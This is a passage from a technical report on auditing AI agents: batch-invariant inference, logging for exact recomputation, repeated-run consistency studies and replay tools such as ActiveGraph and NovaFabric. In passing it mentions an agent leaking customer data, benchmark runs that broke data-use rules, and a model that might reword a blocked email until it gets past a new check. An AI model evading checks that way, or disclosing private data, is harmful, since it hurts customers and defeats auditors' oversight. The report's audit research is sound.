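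Zhao and colleagues tested whether CoRun is deterministic by running 32 prompts per model, alone and then together, and generating up to eight tokens for each. They compared both the text and the exact probability of every token, which can reveal a rounding difference long before it changes the text. Comparing only the text of eight tokens would have missed the problem in the Feynman experiment, where the answers from an ordinary server didn't diverge until token 103. The test still doesn't cover the long texts that agents produce. Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that outputs will repeat, which assumes that the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

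CoRun is a poor fit for a lightly used service, because the server does the work of 256 requests even if only one is active. It suits large offline jobs, such as rerunning thousands of recorded model calls for an audit.

### What exact repetition costs

DeepSeek (2026), in its technical report on DeepSeek-V4, claims that its batch-invariant kernels add minimal overhead overall. The company wrote them for both training and running the model, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. For attention, it uses one kernel that computes a whole text on a single group of cores and another that spreads the text over several groups but adds in exactly the same order. For matrix multiplication, it replaced NVIDIA's library with its own and reports that its version matches or beats the usual speed in most major cases. The claim of minimal overhead comes from the developer, whose account of these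 kernels gives no measurements of that overhead.

The published figures otherwise range from 2% to 74%, partly because they measure different things.

| System and tester | Model and hardware | What the test compared with ordinary operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | No model; matrix multiplication only | Speed of the operation | About 20% slower |
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Time to complete 1,000 requests | 62% longer |
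| SGLang's deterministic mode, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Tokens per second over 4,096 requests | 24–36% lower |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Tokens per second when one request in eleven needs repeatability | 56% lower |
| SGLang's batch-invariant kernels, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | Response time | 10–33% longer |
| The same with the tournament pattern, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, four H20s | Response time | 22–63% longer |
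| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Zhao and colleagues | Three large models, GPU not named | Tokens per second | Up to 74% lower |
| LLM-42, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Tokens per second when one request in eleven needs repeatability | 2% lower |
| CoRun, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B, GPU not named | Peak speed of generation, excluding the slower handling of prompts | 17% lower |
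| DeepSeek-V4's kernels, DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | Not specified | "Minimal", without a figure |

Some of these results disagree less than they appear to. A job that takes 62% longer processes 38% fewer tokens per second, so Thinking Machines' result for a complete workload is close to the upper end of what Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang. The 20% figure leaves out attention and everything else a server does, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the total slowdown. SGLang's results and the 74% for vLLM really do differ, probably because Zhao and colleagues used much larger models.

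Slowing every request by a quarter to a half would be seriously expensive for most companies with an agent. The slowdown would be easier to justify for a hiring agent than for one that summarizes meetings, since a rejected applicant may demand an explanation.

### Recording the conditions and computing the answer again

All of these systems make the output independent of the circumstances. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, instead proposes to let the circumstances vary so that the server runs at full speed, record them, and recreate them when someone needs to check the output. This is a preprint by a single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dated June 2026.

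Cankaya tested unmodified versions of vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, another common open-source program, on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Cankaya compared the model's internal values and token probabilities, typically on inputs of about 10,000 tokens. When comparing different conditions during generation, Cankaya supplied the same tokens in each run so that one changed token couldn't make the rest of the runs diverge.

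Repeated runs were bitwise identical when five conditions stayed the same:

1. **The model of GPU.** Different generations of chip add small groups of numbers differently. Individual cards don't matter, and neither do some differences between products: two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200.
2. **The exact weights.** Operators often compress a model's weights to fewer digits, so the record has to identify the compressed version that actually ran.
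3. **The division of the model among GPUs.** This has to cover both the processing of the prompt and the generation of tokens, since operators can arrange the two differently.
4. **The software versions.** These include NVIDIA's libraries, the program that runs the model, and any custom kernels.
5. **The batch size at every forward pass.**

An operator normally sets the first four when it installs the system, so a log needs to record them only when they change. The batch size changes constantly as requests arrive and finish, so the log needs one extra integer for each forward pass. While a model is generating text, each pass adds one token to every active request. If the office agent wrote 50,000 tokens during a long job, the log would hold 50,000 batch sizes, which would take about 100 kilobytes at two bytes each.

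The log doesn't need to contain the text of the other requests. Cankaya varied that text and found that it never affected the request under study. This matters for privacy, because an auditor could recompute the office agent's email without seeing what the provider's other customers had written.

One integer is not always enough, because many servers process new prompts and continue existing answers in the same pass. Cankaya notes that the log must then also record whether the server was processing a prompt or continuing an answer for each request in the batch, and how long the text was. Agents send a long and growing prompt at every step, and servers often save work by reusing stored results from the previous step. Thinking Machines found that the way a server divides up a text can affect the rounding, so an operator might also have to log what the server reused, which Cankaya's list doesn't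 cover.

The five conditions concern only the arithmetic. Reproducing the text also requires logging the complete input, the temperature, the seed and any other setting that affects the choice of tokens.

### The atomicAdd exception

Recording these conditions doesn't ensure exact repetition if a kernel uses atomic adds, because the order in which the cores finish depends on details such as the chip's temperature and memory state, which ordinary logs don't capture.

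Cankaya found such a case in vLLM. Qwen3-8B, with its weights compressed in the GPTQ format, gave identical results on every run with one kernel. When Cankaya turned that kernel off, vLLM switched to another that calls NVIDIA's atomicAdd function, and repeated runs diverged. Results from the large open model Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied, which Cankaya traced to the kernel that unpacks its compressed weights.

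The older explanation, that concurrent threads cause the variation, therefore holds for a few kernels but not for models in general. In practice, a setting with no obvious connection to repeatability can make exact recomputation impossible. The simplest safeguard is for the operator to run the same input several times under fixed conditions before relying on the log.

### Recomputing a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

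An auditor may not have the same GPU as the operator, and rerunning the model on a different generation of chip gives only approximate agreement. Cankaya found that an approximate rerun couldn't even confirm the recorded batch size, because the differences between an A100 and an H100 were about as large as those between batch sizes.

Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding step of the GPU. It has to imitate the circuits that multiply matrices, which on the A100 add eight products to a running total at once and cut off digits in a particular way. It also has to add numbers in the same order as each GPU kernel. GPUs use quick approximations for functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya measured the chip's output for every possible input and stored the results in tables, one of which is four gigabytes.

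The results were exact in most tests. For one type of block in Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched every value from four GPU models. For the more complex attention block, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared, using a 4,000-token input. It also reproduced a forward pass through all 36 layers on an A100, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

The one remaining mismatch on the H100 occurred with an input of 100 tokens, where about 38% of the values at one stage differed because NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary kernel that the emulator doesn't reproduce. The emulator covers only NVIDIA's chips and has not been extended to mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya argues that these need no new kinds of calculation. Emulating the order of addition probably multiplies the computing work by at least ten, so an auditor could realistically check selected calls but not a whole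 service.

If these results hold up, someone other than the operator could use a complete log to confirm that a particular model, given a particular input, produced exactly the recorded output. This would not show how often the agent discloses private data, since recomputing one call with one seed always gives the same email. No one has yet demonstrated the method on a commercial agent. A test by an independent group would add more confidence than further tests by the same author.

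### What hosted services allow

Most companies send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running their own models, and the provider controls almost everything on Cankaya's list. The customer can choose a model but doesn't have its weights, and normally can't find out which GPU handled the request, how many GPUs shared the work, which kernels ran, or how large the batch was.

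Some OpenAI models accept a seed, which fixes the random draws, but the probabilities the system draws from can still change with the batch. This would explain why OpenAI doesn't promise identical outputs even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

The fingerprint can still help explain a failed rerun. If it changes between two calls, the customer shouldn't attribute a change in the agent's behavior to the prompt alone. But the fingerprint doesn't show what changed or how to restore the earlier configuration, so logging it can't make a rerun succeed.

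How much variation customers see depends on the model and the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Atıl and colleagues (2025), which found that every model tested gave varying output under nominally deterministic settings. The gap between the best and worst task results obtainable from repeated runs reached 70%. This figure is an upper bound for the tasks tested, so it doesn't show how much a typical agent varies.

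Some newer models reject or ignore a temperature setting. If the customer cannot set a seed either, the output is still sampled at random, so two calls can produce different text even if the provider's arithmetic is repeatable. Batch-invariant kernels would be of little use to such a customer unless the provider also fixed or disclosed the seed.

A provider can also change its software without changing the model's name. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software altered a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, even though the weights were the same. A later update, from 12.8 to 12.9, changed nothing on the A100. Customers can't predict whether an update will change the model's values, and if the service supplies no fingerprint, they may not learn that an update happened. Recording a dated model name still helps narrow down the weights, but it doesn't identify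 the software that runs them.

When Anthropic retires a Claude model, its customers can't run that model again, because they never had the weights. The provider might keep a copy and rerun it for a regulator, but it would have to be willing to do so, and it would also need the old software and the same type of GPU. The draft European standard on logging could require a company to keep a hiring agent's logs for years, and the model that ranked the applicants may become unavailable during that time.

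A company that expects to need exact repetition can use a model whose weights it can download, such as DeepSeek-V4, and archive them with the software that runs them. It then has to pay to run the model, and the largest models need many GPUs. A company that stays with a closed model has to save each response when it arrives, since it may never be able to generate the same one again.

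## Repeated-run experiments: how far an agent's behavior repeats

An operator that can't reproduce an agent's output exactly can still run the same case many times and measure how often the behavior changes.

### What counts as the same behavior

Researchers give the agent the same case k times, restore the starting conditions between runs, and compare the results. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* sets out five levels of comparison in its test framework, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH).

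| Level | What the researcher compares | A difference it would reveal in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final outcome | One run sends the email and another refers it to a human |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent called | Only one run consults the outside service |
| Order of tools | The tools, their order and any repeats | One run looks up the customer twice |
| Arguments | The above, plus the input to each call | The runs open different customers' files |
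| Results | The above, plus what each call returned | The same lookup returns a file that a colleague has edited |

Two runs whose tool calls have the same arguments must also use the same tools in the same order. Decisions are compared separately, because an agent can make the same calls and decide differently, or reach the same decision through different calls.

Khatchadourian's main measure is case unanimity, the share of cases on which all k runs agree at the chosen level. A score of 84% means that every run agreed on 84% of the cases, which is stricter than 84% of runs agreeing.

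The score also depends on k. Suppose an agent rejects an application in 90% of runs and accepts it in the other 10%, and the runs are independent. The probability that all k runs agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Eight runs give the same agent more chances to differ, so an agent tested three times per case will tend to look steadier than one tested eight times.

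Yao and colleagues introduced an earlier measure, pass^k, in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, or p^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. An agent that fails every time is unanimous but has a pass^k of zero. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

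In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured both for coding agents. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. To estimate pass^5 for a problem, they calculated the share of all possible five-run groups that had no failures. If an agent solved a problem in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%.

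One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. A company that saw only the average couldn't tell how many of the problems the agent solves reliably.

### How small differences add up

Even an agent that rarely varies at any one step will seldom repeat a long run. If each of 20 steps repeats with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the whole path repeats with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. At 100 steps, the probability falls to about 13%.

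Real steps aren't independent, because once the office agent opens a different file, that file stays in its input and makes later differences more likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then developed into different solutions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. But its tasks took only about two or three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge.

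Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs, since server load can still change the model's arithmetic. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two setups that differed only after a coding agent's first attempt had failed, so the first attempts should have had identical results. At temperature zero, the first attempt passed in one setup and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

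Lowering the temperature can also make an agent worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while the spread between runs stayed the same. An operator who lowered the temperature to satisfy an auditor could lose about a third of the agent's successes without making its overall score more consistent.

### The DFAH experiments

Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 runs from 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one of two synthetic finance tasks. In the compliance task, the agent looks into a transaction alert and decides whether to dismiss it, investigate further or escalate. In the data task, it fixes a faulty record, quarantines it or escalates to a human. Each task has 50 cases. Local models ran each case eight times, and hosted models ran it three times.

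| Task | Model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Data | Claude Opus 4 (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| Data | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Compliance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Compliance | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
| Compliance | GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
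| Compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decisions more consistently than the order of its tool calls. It reached the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%.

An agent can also call its tools in the same order on every run and still change its decision. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, called its tools in the same order on 92% of compliance cases but reached the same decision on only 86%. In three cases, its decision changed even though its tool order never did. A monitor that watched only the tool calls would have missed those changes.

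The small Qwen model's behavior repeated most consistently, even though its eight runs made the test harder. But the Qwen model ran locally with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, while the requests to the Claude models omitted the temperature, so the result doesn't show that small models are more consistent in general.

Case DQ-001, a trade with a negative price, shows what each level adds. Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined the trade in all three runs, but the set of tools differed because only one run called the escalation tool. The other two runs used the same tools in the same order, but the log doesn't include the arguments, so it can't show whether they searched the earlier fixes for the same things.

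Khatchadourian's logs didn't consistently keep the arguments and results of tool calls. When decisions on the same case varied between runs, his software rewrote the log and left the tool outputs empty, so the evidence was missing for the cases that most needed explaining.

Some of the recorded decisions may also not be the model's own. If the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default ("investigate" for compliance, "quarantine" for data), and the logs don't mark these defaults. His later analysis found that "quarantine" was Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 data cases, so the software could have produced some of its 84% unanimity and the repeated decision in DQ-001.

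The models date from 2025 or earlier and the cases are synthetic, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents behave in real banks. The current version of the DFAH paper sets no universal acceptance threshold, so summaries that cite it for a required level of agreement are out of date. That version also drops a sample-size rule and projected stress results that earlier presentations included.

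### The same tasks with newer models

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) fixed several of these problems. In July 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases, kept the arguments and results, and no longer filled in missing decisions.

The follow-up uses a more lenient score, the share of runs that match the most common result. On the old data-task records for Claude Sonnet 4, unanimity was 84% for decisions and 26% for tool order, while the new score is 94.7% and 67.3%. With three runs, the score can't fall below 33%, because even when all three differ, one run still counts as matching itself.

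| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

The newer models still repeated their decisions far more often than their paths. Even when all three decisions agreed, the full path varied in about two-thirds of cases for both models.

In case DQ-003, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in all three runs. In the first run, its search of earlier fixes returned nothing. In the other two, it used a different search term and found a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. A log of tool names alone would not show that only the later runs had this precedent to support the decision.

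Requiring arguments to match exactly also exaggerates the variation. Claude Sonnet 5 worded its reason for escalating DQ-003 differently in each run, and each new wording counts as a new path in the score.

Khatchadourian excluded ten cases because each had a run without a valid record. This left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 data cases, one short of his planned minimum, so he presents the results as descriptive.

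Agents behaved much more consistently on a narrower task. Two local models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, followed a fixed four-tool procedure for reconciling accounts eight times per case. In all 99 cases with complete records, the decision, the text and every argument and result were the same in all eight runs.

Operators may be able to make agents more repeatable by giving them fewer choices, but the restrictions need testing. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a harness with fixed stages and one permitted tool per stage improved repeatability in one of four combinations of model and task, worsened it in two and made no detectable difference in the last. All four repeated perfectly once the harness also required a plan in a set format and checked it before the agent called any tool. Four combinations are too few to show that this would work for most agents.

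### How much the newest agents vary

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

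Consistency was low for all the models and had improved much less than accuracy. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much repeatability depends on the task. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran the model five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. The model completed 44 of the tasks (88%) at least once, and only two of the 220 runs on those 44 tasks failed. On average, it completed 87.2% of the 50 tasks per run.

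The same model was much less consistent when it predicted the results of experiments. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) ran it five more times on each of 29 tasks, in which it ranked alternatives by how well it expected them to perform. The two rankings matched in only 27 of 261 pairs of runs. On a task about underwater adhesives, its scores ranged from 0.238 to 0.975, although all five runs finished normally.

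*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's scores varied less than Claude Opus 5.5's across repeated runs of the same difficult coding task, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 points compared with 13.6. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on more tasks (15, compared with 9), but Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks (47, compared with 36). A company that can check several attempts and keep the best might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 5.5, even though it is less consistent.

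Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the same task varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, yet its overall score was the most stable of any model because gains on some tasks canceled out losses on others. Similarly, a vendor could truthfully claim that its hiring agent shortlists the same share of applicants every time, even if it shortlists different people.

### Which differences matter

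Many differences between runs are harmless, such as whether the office agent checks the calendar before or after the customer's file. Rabanser and colleagues point out that variation is useful in a brainstorming tool.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose deciding in advance which properties of a result the next step of the process relies on. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′), where π extracts only those properties. For a coding agent, these properties might include how the code behaves in tests, its security problems and the files it changed. For the office agent, they could be the email's recipient, the customer data it contains, and whether a human approved it.

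The proposal is conceptual, and it depends on someone choosing the right properties. If the company left customer data off the list, an email that disclosed that data would count as equivalent to one that didn't.

Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-style tasks, 1,140 runs in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time where the order was steady, compared with 61.2% where it wasn't. The consistency of arguments had no significant relationship with correctness, so Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. These results might suggest that it is enough to watch the order of tools and ignore the arguments.

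That conclusion is risky for an auditor because his scoring checked whether key arguments, such as the recipient's address, fit an expected pattern, so two emails with very different contents could both pass. In the email case, the agent takes the same steps whether or not the message contains private data: it looks up the customer, writes the message and sends it. The harmful difference is in an argument, the text of the email. The models also date from 2025 or earlier and ran at temperature 1.0.

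Changes in the set of tools deserve more attention than changes in order. In his older records, Khatchadourian found 122 cases in which every run reached the same decision but the path varied. In 17, only the order of the tool calls changed. In 58, the agent used the same tools a different number of times. In the remaining 47, it used different tools, and in 36 of those the difference involved a control or an action.

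In case DQ-030, one of his examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash decided to escalate in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. Someone reading only the decisions would probably assume that a human had been alerted every time. If the bank's rules required an alert, two of the three runs broke them.

The size of the differences between results also matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put each of its crisis scenarios to eight models five times, collecting single answers rather than agent runs. All five answers matched for 43% of prompts, but for 11% they included both no escalation and a nuclear response. A score that counts only matches would treat that disagreement the same as one between two mild options.

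### Consistent but wrong

An agent that misreads a rule the same way every time will repeat its decision. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a small model had to escalate any discrepancy of 1,000 cents or more. Given a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, it chose to investigate instead of escalating in all three runs.

Khatchadourian found the same problem on a larger scale in two AI judges that decide whether a banking agent may carry out a proposed action. Each judge could allow the action, block it or send it for review. He wrote 108 situations, each with a correct answer under explicit rules, and gave each one to both judges three times.

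| | Language model that writes its verdict | Service that picks from fixed options |
|---|---|---|
| Requests matching the most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts matching the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations judged wrongly all three times | 9 of 101 | 46 of 105 |

The more repeatable judge was much less accurate. It sometimes confused blocking with review, both of which stop the action, but it also allowed the action in 36 of 108 requests that lacked the required evidence.

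High agreement between runs can also come from giving almost every case the same answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade scientific work and found that GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On some of the individual decisions, GPT-6 Astra's answers were identical across runs, partly because it never passed any submission.

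Agreement also doesn't reveal a gap that all the records share. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs and measured agreement again. It stayed at 100% in both cases. Checking for required tools caught the deletions in half of the records. Comparing the records with a separate list, kept by the software that carried out the calls, caught all the deletions.

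### How many runs an auditor needs

Three or five runs are enough to show that an agent varies, but not to measure rare behavior. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Runs of the same pairing typically differed by more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

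Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, including the seven that scored highest. At that rate, an auditor who looked at three runs would have about a 9% chance of seeing a violation, and would need to look at 92 to have a 95% chance.

By the same arithmetic, the company would need 299 runs of the office agent without a disclosure to rule out a disclosure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand would take 2,995 runs. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.53 per short desktop task and $6.34 per long one at its low reasoning setting, so 299 runs would cost roughly $160 for a short task or $1,900 for a long one. This is affordable for a serious complaint, but the company would also need a test copy of its email system and customer database so that the runs did no further harm.

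An auditor who wants to know how an agent tends to behave can use statistical repeatability of this kind instead of exact repetition. Measuring it doesn't require the model's weights or any knowledge of the provider's servers. But the calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the system stays the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent's version and the model's name but still couldn't rule out that the provider changed something during their tests. The company would therefore have to keep repeating the test for as long as it used the agent.

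## Replay experiments: rebuilding a run from its recording

Repeated runs show how an agent tends to behave, but not what it did in a particular run. Although a replay guarantees less than its name suggests, it can rebuild that run from its recording. It doesn't call the model, so it costs little and still works after the provider has retired the model.

### Storing responses and serving them again

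*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes how replay works in ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. The method relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. In practice, changing even one character of the data produces a different hash.

ActiveGraph builds the recording while the agent runs:

1. It computes a hash of each complete model request, including the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format.
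2. It sends the request to the model and stores the response under that hash.
3. It stores the result of each tool call under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

To replay the run, it starts the surrounding code again:

1. The code assembles its first request, as it did originally.
2. ActiveGraph computes the hash of this request and looks it up. If it finds a match, it returns the stored response and makes no model call.
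3. The code processes the response and issues the next request or tool call, which ActiveGraph looks up in the same way, until the run ends.

If the company replayed its office agent's run this way, the harness would first receive the stored request for the customer's file. It would then receive the file as it was that day, even if a colleague has edited it since, and then the stored text of the email. The email tool's result would also come from storage, so nobody would get a second copy.

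A hash alone can't distinguish two identical requests that received different responses. If the agent looked up the customer once before the colleague's edit and once after it, both lookups have the same hash. Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's recorder, avoids this problem by returning each tool's results in the order they were recorded. But it checks only how often each tool ran, so it would miss two different tools running in swapped order. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and requires each request to match the recording in both content and position in the run. The replay stops at the first mismatch.

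### Strict and permissive replay

Replay works only if the code around the model behaves the same way each time. If the harness writes the current time into the prompt, for example, every run produces a different request, and no stored response will match. ActiveGraph therefore requires the code to take the time from the recording. It also forbids the code from generating its own random numbers or accessing files or networks except through ActiveGraph's tools. It doesn't enforce these rules when the agent first runs, so a violation may go unnoticed until someone replays the run.

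ActiveGraph loads a run in permissive mode by default. In this mode, it sends any request that has no match in the recording to the live model and adds the response to the new run's log. In strict mode, it compares every event with the recording and stops with an error at the first difference. Nakajima notes that code that reads the clock will pass a permissive replay but fail a strict one.

Permissive replay suits a developer who has edited a prompt and wants to see how the run changes. It is risky for an investigator, because the replay can mix stored responses with new ones. Unless investigators check which events are new, they could mistake an email the model wrote during the replay for the one the customer complained about.

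### Conditions for a faithful replay

Luan and colleagues study systems in which several agents work together. They list four conditions for a replay to rebuild such a run faithfully:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and its configuration are the same as in the original run.
2. Given the same state, input and response, the surrounding code always takes the same next step.
3. The recording contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. A scheduling decision determines, for instance, which of two agents acts first.
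4. The software returns a stored response only after checking the position and content of the request, and it checks each rebuilt step against a hash of the original.

A company can meet these conditions even if the model is not deterministic. It also doesn't need to know the final prompt that the provider's server assembled, because the replay only has to reproduce the company's own requests. But the replay then won't show what the provider added or removed before the model received the input.

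Many ordinary logs fail the third condition. For example, a trace that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults omits the content of messages and tool results, so a replay has no recorded content to serve.

Even a replay that meets all four conditions doesn't restore the outside world. Luan and colleagues point out that a stored confirmation of a write does not recreate what the agent wrote. Suppose the office agent opened a support ticket early in its run. A replay would return the old confirmation without creating a new ticket. This causes no trouble as long as every response comes from storage. But if the agent then continues live and tries to update the ticket, it will fail where the original run didn't. To prevent this, the company would have to restore the ticket system from a saved copy, or reset it and let the agent open the ticket again.

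### What a successful replay proves

A successful strict replay shows that, given the stored responses, this version of the code makes the recorded requests in the recorded order. The company can use the replay to find out how its own software contributed to a failure. If the harness dropped the instruction not to quote account details, the replay reproduces the request without that instruction, and a developer can step through the code to see why the harness dropped it.

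The replay doesn't show that the model would write the same email again, because the model didn't run during the replay. Nakajima acknowledges this, describing determinism as a property of the log and "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". A replay also can't show that the recording is genuine. If someone had rewritten the stored text of the email, the replay would reproduce the rewritten version, so an auditor needs some protection against changes to the record.

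The published demonstrations mostly test the code. In Nakajima's example, an agent researches three companies for an investor, making 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced identical logs of 671 events, but the example comes with its responses already recorded, so anyone can run it without access to a model. Chawla and Koul replayed six short incidents 20 times and found no differences, but they had used simulated models to create the recordings.

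Variation returns as soon as a live model takes over. Luan and colleagues replayed the beginning of one failed web task identically three times, letting the model continue each time, and it gave three different answers.

### Testing a repair against a recorded failure

Replaying every step from storage can't test a repair to a tool, because the tool never runs. Suppose the company adds a check to its email tool to block emails containing account details. The replay will still return the tool's recorded result, showing the email as sent whether or not the check works.

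Chawla and Koul's solution is cut-point replay, which takes some steps from the recording and runs the others live with new code. In one of their incidents, an agent was supposed to sell about $1,000 of stock. The tool treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test passes the model's recorded tool call to the repaired tool, which blocks the sale.

For all six incidents, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. A complete replay, which served every step from storage, failed both versions. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small, deliberate changes to the repaired tools. The cut-point tests flagged 51 of them, and the complete replay flagged none.

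None of the 141 unflagged changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test built from these recordings could have revealed 110 of them, in some cases because the recorded input never reached the altered code. Each recording tests only one input, so a repaired tool that passes might still fail on the next customer's file. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves, so their results show that the method works as designed, but not how many faults it would catch in a deployed agent.

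For the office agent, a cut-point test could confirm that the new check blocks the recorded email, but it wouldn't show what the agent would do next. A real model might reword the blocked email until it passed.

### A replay without its tool results

In the evaluation of *NovaFabric* published in September 2026, its developer recorded ten runs of a group of agents that decide whether software is ready for release, then replayed them in a "mocked" mode. The replays served every model response without calling a live model, but only two were seen to finish within the five-minute limit. The other eight stalled on network connections.

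The developer traced the problem to missing tool results. NovaFabric had code for serving stored tool results, and that code had passed its own tests, but the program never switched it on, so the replayed agents contacted real servers. To confirm this, the developer replayed a recording with one model call and one remote connection. The agent received the stored model response and then tried to connect to the real machine. A longer time limit wouldn't have helped, because the machine was unreachable.

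The timeouts made the fault visible. An email server would probably have accepted the connection, and a replay of the office agent could then have sent the private data again. NovaFabric has a separate safeguard meant to replace risky tools with dry runs, but an operator shouldn't have to depend on it during a supposedly offline replay.

The replay's own records were also wrong, counting every recorded tool call as "served from cache" when the program had served none. An auditor who relied on these records would have concluded that the replay never touched an outside system. The developer has corrected this count, but a similar false count of model calls, in a mode that executes nothing, remained in September.

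The October 2026 report on *NovaFabric* describes a stricter version. Mocked replay now serves recorded results for several kinds of tool. By default, it ends with an error if a request has no stored response or if a stored response goes unused, which would reveal that the code had skipped a step. The program has five modes:

| Mode | Runs the agent's code again? | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
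| Forensic | No | Inspection of the record |
| Semantic | No | A score for how similar recorded responses are in wording |
| Exact | No | A report on whether the run meets the preconditions for exact repetition |
| Mocked | Yes | The recorded command, with stored model and tool results |
| Intervention | Yes | The recorded command with some responses changed, to see what difference they make; still experimental |

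Two of these names, "exact" and "semantic" replay, changed meaning within a month. In the September paper, exact replay called the model again with the same weights and environment, while semantic replay called a possibly different model and compared the answers by meaning. In October, both modes only examined the existing record.

Mocked replay still has gaps. At the default recording level, NovaFabric keeps only hashes of many tools' results, and it can't reconstruct a customer's file from a hash. It also reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. The October report contains no new experiments, so the figure of two completed replays in ten applies to an older version, and nobody has published one for the current version.

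### Seventy-one failed runs in AppWorld

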